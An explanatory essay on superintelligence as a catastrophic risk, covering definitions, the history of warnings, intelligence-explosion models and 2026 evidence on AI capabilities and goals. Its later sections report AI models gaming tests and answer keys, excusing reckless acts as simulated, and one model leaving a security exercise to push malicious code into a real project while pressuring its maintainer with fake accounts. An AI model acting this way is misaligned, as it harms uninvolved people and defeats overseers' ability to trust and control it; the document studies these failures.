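# Superintelligent AI as a catastrophic risk, and why early AI policy set it aside

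## What superintelligence and catastrophic harm mean

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Some researchers argue that such a system could cause a society to collapse or end the human species, and that the usual instruments of technology policy (retraining programmes, product safety rules, lawsuits) would not contain it. Others think the danger is remote, too speculative to plan for, or a distraction from harms that AI already causes. Most government reports on AI between 2016 and 2019 mentioned the possibility and then set it aside, but governments took it up again after 2023.

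People on all sides use the central words loosely, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from that.

### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

Narrow AI performs one task or a small set of tasks. One example is AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind built to play the board game Go. It started with no knowledge of the game and no record of human play to learn from. Three days later it was stronger than any human player, according to *The Problem* (2024), a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. The program was useless for anything other than Go, and could not play checkers or read a newspaper report of a Go match.

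General AI (often AGI, for artificial general intelligence) is about as able as a person across the full range of intellectual tasks. Such a system could do any office job. It could run a hospital's payroll, answer a supplier's lawyer and plan a warehouse move, learning each task as a new employee would, from handover notes and a few corrections by a colleague. It differs from AlphaGo Zero in its breadth, and it need not be brilliant at anything it does. A narrow program might well beat it at any single task.

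The standard definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a computer system that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest," as quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank. The useful comparison is with an institution. A large cancer institute knows and does far more than any one of its scientists, so a machine that only matched its best scientist would fall well short of superintelligence. A superintelligent system would choose better questions than the whole institute, design better experiments and finish in weeks what would take the staff years. It would also outperform a law faculty and a military planning staff at their own work by a similar margin. It need not be a single mind. Bostrom's 2014 book describes a "collective superintelligence", which an EA Forum reference entry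 summarises as a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Many thousands of copies of one good scientist, working together well enough, might qualify.

Superintelligence therefore requires much more than beating humans at one task, which a pocket calculator can do. In *Superintelligent*, a 2016 reference entry, Yudkowsky grades machines in each domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman (better than all humans most of the time), strongly superhuman, or optimal, where improvement is impossible. On that scale, a superintelligence must be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The optimal grade covers cases like tic-tac-toe, where no amount of intelligence will beat a careful human opponent. Bostrom's definition is a little more lenient because it requires superiority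 only in "virtually all" domains.

Real systems don't fit neatly into categories such as narrow and general AI. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues (2026) and more than 100 contributing experts reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI, under a mandate from the nations that attended an AI safety summit at Bletchley, in Britain. They found that leading systems "may excel at some difficult tasks while failing at other, simpler ones", according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). Such systems are plainly broader than a Go program, but their gaps make them hard to classify as general AI. Brookings counted the language model GPT-4 as narrow, which is a very loose use of the word for a system that writes both poems and computer code.

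In September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", and federal agencies now have to write "Super Intelligence" instead (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order keeps federal law's existing definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. Even a program that recommends films meets this definition. *AI by any other name* (Dickey), published the day after the signing, pointed out that existing legal definitions stay unchanged for now. California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". In the debate about catastrophe, "superintelligence" has its older and much more demanding meaning.

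### Catastrophe, misalignment and loss of control

Catastrophic harm is harm on the scale of a whole society or larger, and it may be irreversible. The collapse of a continent's electricity supply for a year would qualify. A chemical plant explosion that kills two hundred people is a disaster, but it is too small to count as catastrophic in this sense.

Existential risks are the subset of catastrophic risks that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Such a loss includes futures in which people survive but never recover their freedom or their capacity to shape what happens next. The Black Death was a catastrophe that killed a large share of Europe's population, but it was not existential because Europe recovered. Most conceivable catastrophes are not existential, so finding extinction far-fetched is not a reason to dismiss the risk of lesser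 catastrophes.

Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals that differ from those its developers or users intended. Small cases are common. Brookings describes a program that learned a computer racing game by trial and error, with game points as its reward. The developers assumed that points would lead it to win races, but it learned to collect more points by going in circles and never finished the race. The software had not malfunctioned, but the reward did not match what the developers wanted.

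An AI system could have a harmful aim without being misaligned. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, uses the term "rogue AIs" for dangerous and powerful systems that carry out harmful goals, whether or not any human intended the outcome. If a terrorist group built a system to kill people and it began to do so, the system would be rogue in Bengio's sense but aligned with the terrorists.

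Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace important AI systems. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the 2026 safety report treats it as a possible future in which systems operate outside anyone's control, perhaps after they develop the ability to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, found no established definition of the term in the Chinese literature on AI. It distinguishes a machine that stops working according to the rules or to human wishes, like a car with failed brakes, from humans who lose the ability to steer and manage it, like a driver who has passed out.

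That second kind can arrive slowly, without any machine escaping. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) reprinted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, on how it might happen. In it, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines make better ones. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complex for anyone to make unaided, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide." Joy, whose friend had been gravely injured by one of Kaczynski's bombs, admitted with evident discomfort that he saw some merit in the reasoning.

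Misalignment and loss of control are separate conditions, and the worry is that both will occur at once. If people can still switch off a misaligned system, they can try to repair it.

### Three claims that it is easy to mistake for this one

The catastrophic claim concerns software that does something other than what its users want and that nobody can halt. It is often treated as a claim about employment, because a system that could do any office job would put a great many people out of work. But employers would replace staff with such a system because it did what they wanted. In IISD's account of their scheme, Bengio and colleagues class labour market effects as "systemic risks" and loss of control as a malfunction. A government could handle mass unemployment well, with generous benefits and good retraining, and still have done nothing about loss of control.

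Product injury is more similar to catastrophic harm, since it also begins with a malfunction. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists invented information, flawed code and misleading medical advice as ordinary examples from the same safety report. These can hurt people physically or psychologically and expose users to legal liability or financial loss. In each case, an identifiable victim can sue a company in court. The report puts loss of control in the same category, but regaining control could be very expensive or impossible, and damages awarded afterwards are little use if the harm has reached the society that runs the courts.

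Films are a large part of why people confuse superintelligence with conscious, hostile machines, but serious thinkers have done so too. Joy recalls a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998 in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that humans would become robots or fuse with them. The philosopher John Searle replied that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. This is a real objection to Kurzweil's prediction, since anyone who plans to live on as a robot needs to know whether the robot will have experiences. But it doesn't apply to the claim of catastrophic risk, which is about what systems do, and AlphaGo Zero could beat its opponents whether or not it was conscious.

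A superintelligent system would also not need to be hostile to cause catastrophic harm. In Bostrom's best-known example, as Brookings retells it, a superintelligent system with the goal of producing paper clips takes resources from every other activity to make more of them. It comes into conflict with people because they would try to stop it, not because it hates them. Consciousness could still affect whether such systems can exist. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that general intelligence presupposes sentience, and if she is right, machines without feelings will never become generally intelligent. But her argument gives no reason to think that superintelligent systems would be harmless if they did exist.

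### The warning up to 2014

The idea that machines could surpass people and take control is about as old as the computer. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, expected that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing also expected intellectuals to resist the project for fear of losing their jobs, so worries about control and employment appeared together from the start. Nine years later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener made a more technical argument. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in. Checkers programs that learned from their own games could already beat the people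 who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener also warned that such machines act faster than people can follow, so human criticism may come too late. One of Wiener's examples was a bottle factory that is run to maximise output and bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles. Another was a machine that learns nuclear strategy from war games and wins on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it."

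Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a wide readership in 2000 with an essay that named robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as possible causes of human extinction. His main fear was self-replication, because one robot could become many, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) returned to Wiener's problem of the wrong purpose and applied it to a system much more intelligent than its makers. In May of that year, three physicists and a computer scientist published a warning in a newspaper. The article, *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), dealt separately with autonomous weapons in the near term, economic dislocation in the medium term, and, further ahead, machines that might repeatedly improve their own design, a possibility it credited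 to the mathematician Irving Good in 1965. Hawking and colleagues wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all." They complained that few people outside a handful of non-profit institutes were doing serious research on the problem, and remarked that humanity would presumably prepare more seriously if an alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades.

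### The argument in four steps

With the vocabulary in place, the case for catastrophic risk comes down to a short chain:

1. AI could come to far exceed human ability in almost all intellectual tasks.
2. A system that capable could have harmful goals, whether or not anybody meant it to.
3. People might be unable to correct or stop it.
4. The result could be catastrophic.

Each step assumes the earlier ones, and the words "could" and "might" don't specify how likely any of them is. If each step has a 50 percent chance of happening, given the steps before it, the chance of catastrophe by this route is about 6 percent. At 90 percent per step, it is about 66 percent. The views of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imply a chance near the top of that range or above it. They consider wrong goals "very likely" in a superintelligent system and expect human extinction if one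 is built with anything like current methods. Brookings accepted in 2025 that building such a system before anyone has made progress on misalignment would be extremely risky, but recommended that policymakers spend most of their effort elsewhere because it judged the first step to be a remote possibility.

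## Whether AI could far exceed human ability

Whether a superintelligent system can exist is a separate question from whether AI would reach that level suddenly by improving itself. A short passage from 1965 linked the two questions, and people have debated them together ever since. The first step of the case for catastrophe requires only that the system exist. Sudden self-improvement would increase the danger, mainly by leaving people little time to notice a mistake.

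### Good's argument

The passage comes from the mathematician Irving Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. That is superintelligence under an older name. The reasoning then goes roughly like this:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
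2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design machines better than any person could.
3. People designed the first such machine, so a better designer could improve on it.
4. The improved machine would be a better designer again, and could repeat the process.

Good left step 3 unstated, but the argument needs it. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many quotations drop that proviso, but Gizmodo reprinted the full sentence.

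Good's argument has two weaknesses. It assumes a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, so it can't show that such a machine is possible. And "unquestionably" is too strong, because machines could keep improving forever and still gain little overall. If the first redesign raises ability by 10 percent, the next by 5 percent, and each later one by half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also argue against Good that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some necessary input runs short.

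Good was also wrong about the timing. According to a passage on the quotation site organism.earth, Good thought it "more probable than not" that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century. Good was much more accurate about how it would be built, expecting it to use "vast artificial neural circuitry".

Modern versions of the argument start from a more limited machine, one that does AI research about as well as today's professional researchers but could be very bad at law or poetry. This starting point is much easier to believe, but it leaves open whether the improvements would speed up or gradually stop.

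### Speed, copies and the lack of a ceiling

Some arguments for superintelligence do not depend on an intelligence explosion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. This does not mean a machine would think ten million times faster than a person, since one thought may take a great many switches. But AI systems already write prose and code far faster than people do. A system as able as a good engineer, running a hundred times faster, would do a year's thinking in under four days.

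The ease of copying AI systems matters at least as much. Training a human expert takes decades and produces one expert, whereas a company that has trained an AI system needs only the chips to run a second copy. A machine's hardware is also easier to expand than a human brain. The institute gives the example of the human birth canal, which could widen only so far before it interfered with walking upright, and so limited the size of the brain. There is no obvious reason why the limits on human evolution should also apply to intelligence in general. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

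However, most intellectual work lacks Go's fixed rules and undisputed winner. There is also a limit to what adding more researchers can achieve. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that standard growth models treat enough weak researchers as a substitute for any strong one. These models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli rightly finds this implausible. A million copies of a mediocre scientist might still produce only mediocre research. The argument from speed and copying is much stronger if the system being copied is already as good as the best scientists, because buying more chips would then cover most of the remaining distance to a collective superintelligence.

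### A model of AI doing AI research

A small piece of mathematics shows what decides between an explosion and a fizzle. Let $R$ be the cumulative research effort that has gone into AI software, and let the ability of the software be $R^r$. The exponent $r$ is the number of times ability doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that new effort arrives at a rate equal to ability:

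$$\frac{dR}{dt} = R^r$$

Solving this for the time that $R$ takes to double gives, for any $r$ other than 1,

$$T(R) = \frac{2^{1-r} - 1}{1-r}\, R^{1-r}$$

Starting from $2R$ instead of $R$ multiplies this by $2^{1-r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the last. That is about 0.87 times as long for $r = 1.2$ and 1.15 times as long for $r = 0.8$. These look like small differences, but they compound. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

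| $r$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings of $R$ | Rise in ability over that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20.2 years | 256-fold |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years | 1,024-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 4,096-fold |

With $r = 1.2$, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 7.7 years. The model must fail before then, because nothing real becomes infinite. With $r = 0.8$, growth continues without exploding, and a 256-fold rise in twenty years would still be an enormous change. "Ability" here means the amount of research that a given stock of chips can do, so a 256-fold rise would not make anything 256 times as clever.

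The explosive case is possible even with diminishing returns, as long as the AI workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find. With $r = 1.2$, each doubling of ability takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before, but the AI workforce is now twice as productive, so it finishes sooner. With $r = 0.8$, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research, so a workforce that is only twice as productive takes longer each time.

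### Estimates of r, and what the model leaves out

Tadepalli, an economist at the AI policy institute GovAI, estimated $r$ at 1.07 in October 2026 by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. The computing needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff grows by a factor of about 2.4. The 95 percent interval for $r$ runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so in the model above, each doubling could take anywhere from one and a half times as long as the last to about a third as long. Tadepalli also collects earlier central estimates, including 0.83 from computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 from computer vision, and 1.89 from language models. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether $r$ is above or below 1.

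The simple model also assumes that AI can do every research task from the outset. Tadepalli drops this assumption and finds that an explosion also requires the share of tasks that only humans can do to shrink fast enough, or those tasks hold back everything else. On recent trends, this condition looks easier to meet than the one on efficiency. Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Most of the uncertainty that better data could remove is about the speed of efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

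The most serious omission in Tadepalli's model is computing power for experiments. The model counts only the computing that runs the automated researchers, and leaves out the chips they would need to train and test anything. Even a brilliant AI researcher has to wait for a training run to finish. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10 percent. If clever ideas can't replace most of those experiments, a fixed stock of chips would stall the process even with $r$ above 1. An attempt to measure how well research labour can substitute for experimental computing was inconclusive.

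Cunningham, of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, and colleagues tried to get around this by estimating how much each improvement in AI speeds up research. They measured improvement in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. They roughly estimate that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, which is below that threshold but seems to be rising.

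They also describe how a real acceleration could be temporary. Suppose two steps in training a model each account for half the cost, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI made that step free, the total cost would only halve. Progress would speed up, then stall until people or AI learned to improve the other step.

### The case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that sustained acceleration would then leave them as far above the cleverest humans as those humans are above mice. Thorstad thinks such a large claim needs strong evidence, and doesn't find it in the leading defences. David Chalmers, for instance, argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems, citing Alan Turing, who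 designed a computer when the average person designed none. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Some of Turing's contemporaries were also probably more intelligent than Turing and designed no computers.

Thorstad's evidence for diminishing returns is good. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but they had to spend more and hire more staff to do it because their research became eighteen times less productive. These figures are evidence against expecting growth to accelerate by default. They don't settle whether $r$ is below 1 for AI software, because drug companies couldn't use new drugs to do more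 research, as AI developers might with better software.

Objections based on bottlenecks and physical limits are harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest is unchanged, the whole process runs only ten times faster. New chip factories take years to build, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms across. Thorstad also cites a 1960 model that wrongly projected an infinite human population by 2026.

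Thorstad's last objection is that exponential growth in computing has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go ratings. This is true, but a linear gain in ratings can be a large gain in ability. On the Elo scale used in chess, a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as much as their opponent, and another 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten again. Linear gains on this scale took programs well beyond every human player. Thorstad's objections together make a strong case against confidence in an intelligence explosion, but a much weaker one against machines far exceeding human ability after some decades of ordinary progress.

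El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, relies on the historical record instead. Sixty years after Good, El Louadi found no case of sustained, open-ended self-improvement. Experiments aimed at it made modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and human researchers conceived every major architectural change from 2023 to 2025. El Louadi adds that annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. That comparison is weak because scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as systems approach that limit. The main observation was sound at the time, and its strongest test came the following year.

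### What AI systems could do in 2026

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared AI systems with human experts at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill researchers call experimental taste. People had often named taste as the part of research that machines would lack. Taste is hard to test because a good programmer with poor ideas can look like a good scientist. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore had the "Researcher", either a human or the AI model under test, describe each experiment in words. A separate AI model, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported back.

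The test had eight tasks, all drawn from AI research and kept secret so that no model could have seen them in training. A published sample task, which was not used in the test, was to choose 500 million words and word fragments from a pool ten times larger, in nine languages, so that a small language model trained on them would predict new text as well as possible. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

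The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), which roughly means it reached a matching score in less than half the computing time. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. This measure of efficiency had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

The details are less favorable to the AI models. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that a program could score quickly and clearly, which real research seldom allows. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of two other Claude models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated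 an experiment. None of the 540 final submissions by AI models contained a component that was new to the literature, but the human experts didn't invent anything either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for an invention.

The models look weaker at choosing which problem to work on, which TasteVal does not test. Anthropic built a separate benchmark for this from 92 pairs of research proposals in AI safety, and estimated that human researchers agree with its verdicts 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60 percent of the time.

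The results in mathematics are more dramatic. An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, open since 1946, and nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, as The Decoder reported in May 2026 in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. By July a counterexample found with Claude Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao remarked in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force. In November a research system running a non-public Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). These results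 make it hard to describe such systems, in El Louadi's words, as "narrow, statistically trained artefacts", or to maintain that they only rearrange what people already know. But proofs are an ideal task for AI because wrong ones can be caught. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI may advance quickly in work that is easy to check, which includes much of mathematics and programming, without a matching advance in work that is not, whereas the first step of the argument requires advances in both.

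AI already does much of the work inside AI laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. In one trial, Claude agents worked on getting a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers in about a week. The agents needed 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

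OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes it as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist hoped the industry would slow down.

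### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

None of this amounts to an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. People are poor judges of this, and Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. Even a real fourfold gain would not make AI progress four times faster, because the chips are no faster than before and somebody has to review the code. Code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

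Researchers disagree about how much faster progress would be. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research disagrees sharply and guesses that it would be enough for researchers to work about five times faster. Firm believers in a coming explosion don't claim that it has started. In a comment on the newsletter Hyperdimensional, a member of the forecasting group AI Futures Project put the overall speedup from present systems below 50 percent and expected the explosion around the time AI can do all of the research.

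TasteVal can be read either way. The models' efficiency rose sharply after December 2025, but the quality of their final results kept doubling about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Efficiency can rise faster than quality because scores tend to climb steeply and then flatten, so a slightly better researcher can save many hours. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their efficiency trend into the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the loop became self-sustaining across most of the plausible range, provided that AI ran the whole laboratory and no money went to human salaries. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop became self-sustaining only under favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training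 a model. On those figures, AI would have to replace nearly all of the researchers before the loop could sustain itself.

For now, AI progress depends on people paying for more computing. The amount used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which has been enough for AI to surpass the best humans at a growing number of tasks without Good's mechanism. Cunningham and colleagues warn that power, capital or the size of the economy may eventually limit that growth. If this happens before AI can do the research itself, AI may stop surpassing humans at new tasks well before it reaches "almost all intellectual tasks".

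## Why a highly capable system might pursue harmful goals

An AI system that far exceeded human ability would be dangerous only if it used that ability harmfully. A terrorist group could build one for that purpose, but most of the argument concerns systems whose developers mean well. It makes four claims about them:

1. People find it hard to specify goals, so a system may satisfy the letter of an instruction and miss the intent.
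2. Training can produce a goal other than the one it rewards.
3. High ability does not by itself bring good aims.
4. Many different goals give a system reasons to gain power and avoid shutdown.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Bad instructions and imperfect training are two ways a system could end up with a wrong goal. If the claim about ability is right, we can't count on a clever enough system to notice the error and correct it. The claim about power matters most, because if it were false, most wrong goals would be little more than a nuisance.

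### Satisfying the letter of an instruction

King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) use the story in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* to show how much a wish can leave out. Machines optimize rewards just as literally. The racing program that went in circles to collect points is one example, and Thorstad (2026) collects several more in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. One agent was rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, so it learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another system was meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the top of the red brick, so it learned to stand the brick on end.

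In each case the reward measured something that usually accompanies what the developers wanted. A more capable system can find more situations in which it can earn the reward without producing the result they wanted, so many people expect the problem to grow with ability. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

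Thorstad objects that Russell's system is oddly stupid for a superintelligence, since it has processed the whole biomedical literature but cannot work out what the request meant. Crude formulas such as "maximise viewing time" do go wrong in this way, but people can instruct a language model in ordinary words, and it can already interpret much of what they mean. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer fast, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused, answering that its goal would be to save lives, "not to create unnecessary harm."

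This is a good reason to stop worrying about machines that misread requests like the genie in a fairy tale. But developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and each attempt gets a score. That score can be wrong even when the model understands the task. Anthropic looked for signs of this in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It used an AI classifier to search training records for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion and then broke the constraint. Across five recent Claude models, the classifier flagged 1.7 to 4.1 percent of episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training.

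The most common pattern, found in 42 percent of the flagged episodes for a model called Claude Mythos 5, was that the model reasoned that the tests would not check. In one episode of a different kind, it understood the question and worked out that the correct answer was 7, but gave 6 because it guessed that the answer key had 6. These are small offences, and they did not become more common as training went on.

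### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

Even with a perfect reward, a system can learn the wrong goal, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well in the training situations, and several different goals may produce the same behaviour there. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. It also picked up the goal of collecting keys, which did no harm as long as more keys meant more open chests. When its surroundings contained plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Unlike the tomato reward, the reward for opening chests was exactly right. Another agent, which learned to harvest trees in a place full of them, learned to chop as fast as possible and caused deforestation in new environments.

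Thorstad replies that these are toy systems, and that a model trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge, and then on many kinds of task, is far less likely to pick up a strange goal by accident. When he suggested to GPT-4o that it hoard keys, it replied that the game gave points for chests. Nobody has yet found misgeneralisation on anything like the scale a catastrophe would need.

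Broad training helps, but only where it covers the situations that matter. Developers cannot give a system a real opportunity to take power from people and then correct it if it accepts. Newer evidence from large models also suggests that rewarding a system for cheating in training can lead to worse behavior. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then gave this variant and eight ordinary models a simulated security exercise that they could not complete honestly. The cheating variant attacked a simulated outside company in 38 percent of runs (with an error bar from roughly 26 to 52 percent), and the ordinary models never did.

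A second example comes from training tasks, many of which take place on mock websites, where a model that concludes "this isn't real" is correct. Anthropic suspects that this biases its models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying the situation wasn't real. In one episode, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card.

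The same research gives some support to Thorstad's more hopeful view, because better training helped. Anthropic had built impossible training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. When it continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with a wider set of these tasks, the model's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1. Anthropic had left the early versions of these tasks out of its training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and its employees had found the resulting model much more usable. The company now considers leaving them out a mistake. So developers can influence which goals a model learns, but they may not know at the time which choices matter, and a more obliging model may be less safe.

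### Whether intelligence brings good aims

Bostrom coined the term "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, be combined with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding means to an end. Changing a single sign in a chess program's code can make it search for the worst move instead of the best, with the same skill. In the eighteenth century, David Hume similarly argued that people cannot work out what to want by reason alone.

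Many people doubt that a real superintelligence would pursue harmful goals. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told a newspaper in 2024 that she did not believe such a system "wouldn't care about our values". One serious argument for this view is that present systems learn from human writing, which is full of moral reasoning, so they gain moral understanding as they gain ability. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that switching itself off was better than disempowering humanity. The orthogonality thesis does not answer this argument, because it only concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It could be true even if every advanced system ever built had decent aims.

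Understanding human values is different from acting on them, and an incident in July 2026 gave researchers an unusually direct way to test this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had asked AI models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that internet access was deliberately on and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In the worst case, Mythos 5 left the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, using fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test and refused the code. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of its 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports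 that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the incident with simulated tools, starting from the summary of its work that Mythos 5 had just before it submitted the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue its task, and in others they stopped it and asked about the maintainer. When asked after about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when left to continue after all 16, it still went on with the attack in every run.

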